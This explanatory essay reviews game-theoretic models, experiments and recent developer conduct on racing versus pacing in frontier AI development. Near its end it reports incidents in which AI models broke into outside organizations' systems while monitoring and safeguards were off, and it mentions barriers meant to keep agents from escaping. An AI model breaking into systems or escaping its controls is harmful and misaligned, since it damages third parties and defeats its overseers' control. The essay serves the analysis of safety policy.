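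Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the most powerful version of a weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a weaker version with a 5% chance. Researchers then get the powerful version down to 15%, and the states decide this is low enough to switch. The safety research has tripled the risk. If the researchers continue and get the risk down to 3%, everyone is better off than at the start. The switch to the more powerful version is called *risk compensation*, and it happens only when competitors have been avoiding that version. If they are already using it, making it safer reduces the risk.

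### Racing toward a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

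A company can expect to benefit from building AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the first AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 2 for every company, including the winner. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 1 and the others gain nothing. On average, winning is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2, and losing is worth −0.8. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a company expects the others to go ahead, it is better off winning than losing, so it has a reason to compete. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

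This may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions of dollars in it. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such companies could sincerely want regulation, because rules that apply to everyone would ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the example, joining the race is reasonable for each company only because the others are in it.

In this model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can let them spend more on both safety and speed. A limit on computing power might therefore make such a market less safe. Dziuda suggests that governments may do better to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

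### When competition makes products safer

All these models assume that safety work slows a company down and brings it little in return. In many industries, though, safety attracts customers. Askell and colleagues explain that if buyers know and care how safe each product is, they will avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, if a safe system gained more from its reputation than it lost in speed, its score would rise with its safety, and companies would compete to be safer.

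Liability can have a similar effect. Suppose the winner of the two-company race has to pay damages worth a third of the prize if its AI causes a disaster. A company that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 is still more likely to arrive first, but its expected payoff falls from 50% of the prize to 48.9%. Neither company gains by cutting safety first, so both stay fully safe.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

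They expect those incentives to be weaker for AI. Neither buyers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a complex model is. The developer may not know either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if its customers would pay for more. Customers can wait to see which systems fail, but this exposes them to the failures, some of which may be irreversible.

Many of the people AI could harm aren't customers. A faulty car brake can injure pedestrians as well as the driver, and an AI that controls critical infrastructure could hurt far more people. Liability covers some of this harm, but a company can't pay more than it has. If the worst disaster would cost a hundred times what the company is worth, its owners have little financial reason to work harder to prevent it than to prevent one that would just bankrupt the company.

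Competition may therefore improve the kinds of safety that buyers notice and do much less for other kinds. A business customer will soon find out if its invoice-paying agent sends money to the wrong account, and may switch to a competitor. The customer probably cannot tell whether the developer tested the agent for rare catastrophic failures, and may not pay extra for those tests.

### An experiment with people

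Economic models show what calculating players would do. Researchers have also tested how people behave in a game based on a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. In that model, companies that ignore safety move faster by a factor of *v* but may suffer a setback, with probability *q*, that costs them everything they have earned. When the prize is large and close, the companies do better on average if all of them are safe, provided that

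*q* > 1 − 1/*v*

Unsafe companies earn *v* times as much as safe ones but lose it all with probability *q*. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast (*v* = 1.5), companies are all better off being safe when *q* is above 33% and all better off cutting corners when it is below. But companies that copy whatever has been most profitable for others settle on safety only if *q* is above 78%, so between 33% and 78% they all end up unsafe although they would be better off safe. The result for *q* below 33% counts only the developers' winnings and losses, so it doesn't show that cutting corners would be good for the public.

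Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this into a game for pairs of people recruited online. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round onward, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

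A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

The rules create a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. But even at 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against someone who always chooses Safe wins the prize and can expect about 99 units.

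Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither of the main ones. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict people's choices, and it didn't. The researchers added the 10% version later. They report a modest difference between it and the other two but describe its direction inconsistently. In one caption they report more Unsafe choices at the higher risks, but their regressions suggest fewer.

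They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the other player had just done so. In one of their main regressions, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. This fits the idea that one company's carelessness spreads to its rivals. But the link was weaker, and fell just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game.

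The evidence about falling behind is more fragile than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, after a round in which both players had been Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler regression, the relationship was slightly reversed. The researchers warn that all these patterns are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

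The experiment's main limitation as evidence about rivalry is that it did not vary competition. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so there was no comparison group playing alone. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, while the disasters that worry most people in this debate would hurt others too.

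### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player game and compared their choices with those of 340 of the human players. People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so in 17%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Google's three Gemini models chose it much more often, in 73% to 83% of those rounds. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

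Players with similar averages could still play differently. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns, and people followed all of them, while most of the models kept to a few. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

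In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages recklessness. But when its instructions said the head of its company liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading or tied and 50% when last. Unsafe play also didn't rise steadily with the number of players, although the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict that it does.

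These figures are weak evidence of how such models would handle real safety decisions, and it isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. The seven models compared with people did not include this one, and they may understand the game much better. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Whether the story around the game affected the choices then depended on which letter stood for Safe, which shouldn't matter to a player who follows the rules.

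### Rushed science and rushed drug reviews

Studies outside the laboratory cover people with real careers and products at stake. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and often race to publish first. The scientists put their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of each structure's quality. Few other fields have such a direct way to check whether haste leads to worse work.

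Hill and Stein's model of competition between scientists resembles an AI race. A scientist who spends longer on a project produces better work but runs a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists in the model rush them the most and do them worst. In the data, too, protein structures that looked more important in advance drew more competition, took less time and were of lower quality.

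Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are just harder to study by looking at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these scientists' work on important proteins should have fallen as much as everyone else's. It fell less, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the decline. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, counting from the archive's founding in 1971.

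Scientists rushed even though coming second wasn't a disaster. Hill and Stein's earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams who lost such a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although the winners received more attention. So people may cut corners for a much smaller prize than the one AI developers say they are competing for. But other scientists can usually redo a poor protein structure. People might be more careful if a mistake could cause a catastrophe, and a study of protein structures can't test that.

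The second study concerns the target dates that American law gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for deciding on new drugs. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review to ten months, or six for priority drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues collected the approval times of all new types of drug that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They looked at how approval times changed once there were deadlines, and whether drugs approved just before a deadline later proved less safe.

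A study found that the FDA approved many drugs right before its deadline for a decision. According to Harvard News Office (2008), these drugs were more likely to need new warnings or manufacturing changes, or to leave the market for safety reasons. The FDA has no competitor, so the study is about time pressure, not rivalry. But it is relevant to a company that sets its release date by guessing when a rival will launch, because the company's safety team also has to decide by a date that doesn't depend on the evidence.

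The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter's team revised its figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the original paper found severe safety problems in 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five of the FDA's most serious warnings, but said the agency's own data had missed many more. The corrected percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can noticeably change the comparison.

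Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that its data contained several clear errors and that it left out obvious factors that could explain the link. They repeated the analysis with corrected data. One such factor might be the drugs themselves, since reviewers probably take longest over the drugs they doubt most, and those could turn out to be more dangerous even if nobody hurried.

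## What slowing down achieves, alone and together

Scientists who race to publish do worse work, but an AI developer that slows down doesn't necessarily make the world safer. *Pacing* means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Its supporters expect researchers to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. Whether that lowers the total risk depends on how fast researchers learn, what AI is already in use in the meantime, and how rivals respond.

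### How a month of delay can help or hurt

A *hazard* is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 1% a month comes to a *cumulative hazard* of 0.12 over a year, which means a chance of disaster of 1 − *e*<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%.

Delay affects two kinds of hazard differently. *State hazard* comes from keeping a dangerous model in use, and it builds up every month until somebody makes the model safer or withdraws it. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

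Suppose a company's current model has a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster each month, and training its successor carries a one-time 10% chance of causing one. Safety researchers are learning fast enough to cut that 10% by a twentieth each month. Waiting one month adds 0.2 percentage points of risk from the current model but removes 0.5 points from the next one, so it lowers the overall risk. Waiting would raise the overall risk if the researchers were learning nothing, or if the current model's monthly chance of causing a disaster were 0.8%.

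### Three companies and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds both kinds of hazard into an economic model of three equally capable companies. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%.

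Computing power doubles every six months, and better models make research faster, so progress accelerates. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the companies cover the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. Gan assigns three quarters of the total hazard to those three months.

At any moment the hazard is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

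where *F* is the level of capability, *h* is the state hazard at that level and *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

Gan defines the *value of a month* as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. When the companies put half their computing power into capability research, it is about 8.3%. The extra safety knowledge lowers the hazard by about 10.8%, but keeping dangerous models in use for longer raises it by about 2.6% (the figures are rounded). If safety research produced no knowledge, the value of a month would be negative at every speed, and even perfectly coordinated companies would have no reason to slow down.

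Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all three companies, to maximize their combined expected profit. A month of delay costs them 0.25% of that profit, because later profits are worth less. They should therefore keep slowing down until one more month would lower cumulative hazard by only 0.25%.

A company that chooses for itself reasons differently. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to it for the same reason as before, plus 2.5% for a better chance of winning the commercial prize, or 2.75% in all. If it delays alone, it reduces only the hazard from its own system, which is a third of the total. So it accepts another month only if a month is worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, with *N* companies, the two conditions for accepting a month of delay are

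- common rule: value of a month ≥ *r*
- racing company: value of a month ≥ *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets π at one half and κ at 0.075. With that κ, a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

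Two forces therefore speed up the race. Companies compete for the prize, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The table shows the effect of removing one or both forces. It also gives results for a less dangerous scenario, in which full speed carries a 25% risk. The figures marked "about" follow from Gan's formulas and reported percentages.

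| Arrangement | Months, 75% scenario | Chance of catastrophe | Months, 25% scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% | 18 | 25% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% | about 33 | about 10% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | about 37 | 33% | about 37 | about 8% |
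| A common rule sets one pace for all | 69 | 6% | about 48 | 4% |

Gan takes the 18 months as an assumption from a published scenario and chooses κ so that racing companies go at that speed. The model adds the comparison with 69 months under a common rule.

In the 75% scenario, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the companies already count all the hazard from their own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the hazard acts as though every benefit of speed were three times as large. The contest accounts for about 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders.

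The common rule would leave only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, because smaller cuts add little time. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% extends the period only from 18 months to 22, since a slower company reaches each later stage with more computing power.

If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, it could at best reduce the risk from 75% to 47%. Twelve months is also about the longest lead that Amodei thinks American companies usually have over Chinese models. On these numbers, a domestic agreement that used the whole lead would be well worth having but would still leave a roughly even chance of catastrophe.

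In this model, more safety work doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% for the same amount of safety work under a common limit on speed. This resembles the risk compensation in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model.

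Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated pace. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up everyone's systems equally. Each company would then weigh the whole hazard against its own gain. Real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and what they published would also inform foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

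### How much depends on the 75%

The model's 75% chance of catastrophe is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan describes it as part of a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. In the same example, the group judged that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to 40%, and Gan sets the rate of learning from safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the period has that effect. The model's large gains from delay therefore depend on the assumption that a year of research could reduce the risk that much.

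The alternative figure of 25% is one forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. At 25%, a common rule still cuts the risk by 21 percentage points, but the value of a month at full speed falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. The ignored danger to others therefore becomes a larger cause of the gap, on average, than the prize.

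Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Below about 11.8%, the model can't reproduce companies racing at the assumed speed, however strongly the contest rewards arriving early. Nor can it when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger then falls within fewer months, and a company whose rivals put half their computing power into research would do better to either slow almost to a stop or go as fast as it could.

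Other changes to the assumptions matter less. If the period takes 36 months at full speed, the common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. If safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, the risk is 89% when companies race and 7% under a common rule. The advantage of a common rule therefore depends much less on the assumptions than the exact figures do.

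### Lives lost while waiting

A month of delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures for diseases and plentiful robotic labor, and conclude that nobody should take slowing down lightly. People whom a new cure would have saved may die before it arrives. Gan models only the companies' stakes and refers readers to other work on the wider trade-offs for society, including a 2026 paper by Nick Bostrom.

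About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or about 0.06% of them each month. Suppose, very generously, that safe advanced AI would have saved them all, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. By this rough calculation, a month of delay prevents more deaths among people alive today than it causes if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe by more than 0.06 percentage points.

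That is a quarter of the 0.25% that Gan's common rule requires. In Gan's scenario, a planner who cared only about saving as many living people as possible would go even more slowly than the profit-maximizing companies. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent those generations from being born.

When the danger is smaller, a delay can lose more lives than it saves. If the total risk is 1% and a year of delay would halve it, the delay saves 0.5% of people, but about 0.75% die while waiting. Moving faster is also better if a delay would add little safety knowledge. The lives lost while waiting are therefore a good reason to reject a delay that nobody uses well, and a reason to hurry when the risk is already very low. They don't justify a company skipping safety work in a dangerous race, where each month of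 research could save far more people than are lost by waiting.

### One company alone

A single company can't impose a common rule. Gan therefore calculates what happens if one of the three companies adopts the slow pace and the others respond as they like. The rivals slow down a little, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

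Most of the improvement comes from the slow company's own system. If its rivals had not changed pace, the risk would have been about 61%. The rivals slow down because one competitor is out of contention, which gives each of them a better chance of the prize and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up instead.

If one company holds back alone, its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 100. Milder restraint isn't proportionately more effective. If the company cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

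This partly supports the premise that the rival will build the system anyway, since the rivals do go on. But part of the danger comes from the company's own system, and the company can still remove that part. We can't use the model to decide whether a careful company should stay in front to keep a careless one from winning, because its three companies are equally careful and equally dangerous.

### What a short delay buys

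In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" given how short the leads are (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that the delay affects a single pretraining run while other research and development continues. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer the model will be if Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as it intends.

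The group expects more from a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project modeled the effect on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
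|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement to a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already available, which is only slightly behind the new one.

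None of these measures comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few months could still matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore favors a pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

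However, rivals may also slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The companies can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and avoid expensive mistakes. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this.

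If American companies held back each new model for six months, their followers would also wait six months for something new to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects such a delay to preserve most of the true gap and perhaps widen it. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates about untried policies, but they weaken the first premise of the argument for cutting corners, that a rival would build the same system by the same date anyway, because a rival that depends on the leader's work would be delayed too.

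### When two rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each company chooses one pace and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn, but more slowly than a company can advance at full speed. There is no danger while both stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, both face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

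Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The next table shows how fast a company's expected profit grows or shrinks each year, allowing for the chance of a disaster. Both companies start at the threshold, and each chooses once and cannot respond later.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | It races, rival paces | It paces, rival races |
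|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | +2% | +3% | +6% | −2% |
| 3% a year | +2% | +1% | +4% | −4% |
| 6% a year | +2% | −2% | +1% | −7% |

If the annual chance of catastrophe is 1%, both companies do better by racing than by pacing, so they have no reason to want an agreement. Everyone else might want one, because a risk that is profitable for the companies could still be terrible for the public.

At 3%, the two companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both would be better off if both paced, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does. A promise to pace isn't enough, because each company would gain by breaking it.

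At 6%, they have a *coordination problem*. Each wants to do what its rival does, whether that is pacing or racing. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement that the other kept, so each mainly needs confidence that the other will keep it.

Being able to watch and respond makes cooperation easier. With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's results are as follows:

- If the hazard is below 2% a year, racing is stable and permanent pacing isn't.
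- Between 2% and 5%, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above 5%, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

"Stable" means that neither company could do better by changing only its own behavior. Above the lower limit, both companies would do better pacing together than racing together. They give up 2% a year of growth by pacing, so they prefer it once the hazard exceeds 2%. Above the upper limit, a company with a small lead would gain by holding at the threshold until its rival caught up, even if the rival was certain to go on racing. The company gives up 5% a year of growth by holding back, so doing so is worthwhile once it avoids a hazard of more than 5%.

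In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Suppose each company goes slowly as long as the other does, and both race forever if either starts racing. A company that started racing would gain only until its rival noticed and responded, and it would gain nothing if the rival noticed at once.

That makes the companies' beliefs about each other largely self-fulfilling. If each is sure the other will race regardless, both race, and each seems to have been right. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a company starts slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. It earns 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it races immediately, and 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. Pacing keeps it safe for a short period, but it loses the lead. If the rival had been willing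 to pace after catching up, the same restraint could have made both companies permanently safe.

Pacing also has to start early enough. If a leader is already far above the threshold, safety research would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing. During the wait, its existing system would remain dangerous, like the models already in use in Gan's scenario.

### Seeing and trusting a rival

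Companies often develop a model internally long before the public sees it. Fudenberg and Koh find that this secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. With a six-month delay before anyone notices, a company racing at twice its rival's pace gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and may keep it after the rival starts racing too. Pacing then holds only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators working within each company could shorten it by reporting on unreleased models.

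At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange, which sounds more like a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma, though neither executive had to act on his answer.

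In that paper, a company that stops developing AI can never restart, and the hazard comes from developing AI, not from using it. Once both companies have stopped, they are safe and keep earning profits from what they have built. When the hazard is low compared with the profit from further development, each company keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, each wants to stop only if the other does.

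If each company can see immediately when the other stops, they will race only up to a definite point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If the rival takes time to notice, the company that stopped may fall behind and still face the danger its rival is creating. When detection is slow enough, both can continue until disaster is certain, even though both would rather stop together.

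Slow detection alone may have to be extreme to make racing forever self-sustaining. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, a company that keeps developing can expect a disaster after one unit of time on average, while news of a stop would have to take more than 15 units on average to arrive. Even then, racing forever is the worst of the possible outcomes, and the companies might still manage to stop.

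Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each company thinks its rival may be a reckless one that will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is sensible:

| Chance that the rival is sensible | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
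| Above about 17% | Two sensible companies are less and less likely to race forever as trust grows |

These thresholds are low because, in the example, racing is so dangerous and stopping together is so rewarding. If the danger were smaller, a company might need much more trust before it would stop first.

Better monitoring doesn't always help when companies have little trust in each other. If each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is sensible, they can still stop together if news that one has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to reach the other. If the news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news takes less than about 0.6 units, because a sensible rival will then follow almost immediately.

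## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

The models in the last two sections predict that companies in a close race will neglect safety, but may slow down together if they can see and trust one another. Since 2025 the leading American developers have done some of both. It is often hard to tell whether competition was the reason, because companies rarely admit that a rival made them drop a precaution and have an interest in advertising any they add.

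### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's case is the easiest to judge because the company itself named competition as a reason for withdrawing a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the revised policy, Anthropic justifies the change with the argument quoted in the first section, that a pause by one careful developer would leave the least careful ones setting the pace. It now promises a delay only if it has a significant lead.

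Nobody has shown that this change has made any model more dangerous. The old promise may also have been worth little, if Anthropic would have broken it under pressure. But the new promise lapses when a competitor is close behind, which is when the danger is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It also differs from the promise that keeps both companies safe in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is to go slowly as long as the other does.

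OpenAI has a clause about careless rivals in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Since April 2025 the company has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that it would first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment
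- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- make sure that its safeguards remain at a more protective level

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within days. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later its *Path to Astra* still cited the April 2025 version.

The third condition matters most, because an adjustment that met it would not raise expected harm and so would not count as cutting a corner. Whether a company can meet it depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a rival's unguarded model already helps anyone break into computers. If OpenAI loosens its filters against hacking requests, it may add little danger, because attackers could have used the rival's model anyway. But if OpenAI weakens the barriers that keep its own agents from escaping, it creates a new danger on top of the rival's. The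 clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

There is no sign that OpenAI used the clause in the summer of 2026. Its main account of its safeguards from that period, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes stricter requirements and doesn't mention what rivals were doing.

### Shorter tests and missing safeguards

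Outsiders can rarely see how thoroughly a company tests, even when its policy is published. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. The update also gave automated tests a larger role, supplemented by in-depth reviews.

Automated tests may find as many problems as human testers in less time, or they may miss problems that patient human testers would have found, so the length of a review alone doesn't show whether a developer cut corners. Showing that competition caused the shorter reviews would also require evidence about how OpenAI set its schedule, such as a message moving a launch forward because a rival was about to release. Reports that reviews got shorter make it plausible that competition was the cause, but they don't establish it.

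The evidence is better for models that companies use internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned reporters in late September that AI companies often run their most powerful models with important safeguards switched off. Chan said that this, along with too little *red teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he didn't name one. The two had just published a paper whose coauthors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark.

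OpenAI has admitted that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic has admitted that when its models broke into three organizations' systems, they lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions.

Competition doesn't obviously explain everything OpenAI did. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. That was a good reason to remove refusals, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, but not to stop monitoring, since a monitor that raises an alarm doesn't make the model any less capable. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring where it thought the risk was highest, on models its staff were using and on the training of its leading models, which would mean it misjudged the risk.

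Cost may have mattered too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. A company short of computing power and competing closely with a rival has an incentive to avoid that expense. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it left monitors off for this reason.

### OpenAI's pauses

The Hugging Face break-in also led to the first of several slowdowns. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 7 the company announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and it halted any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

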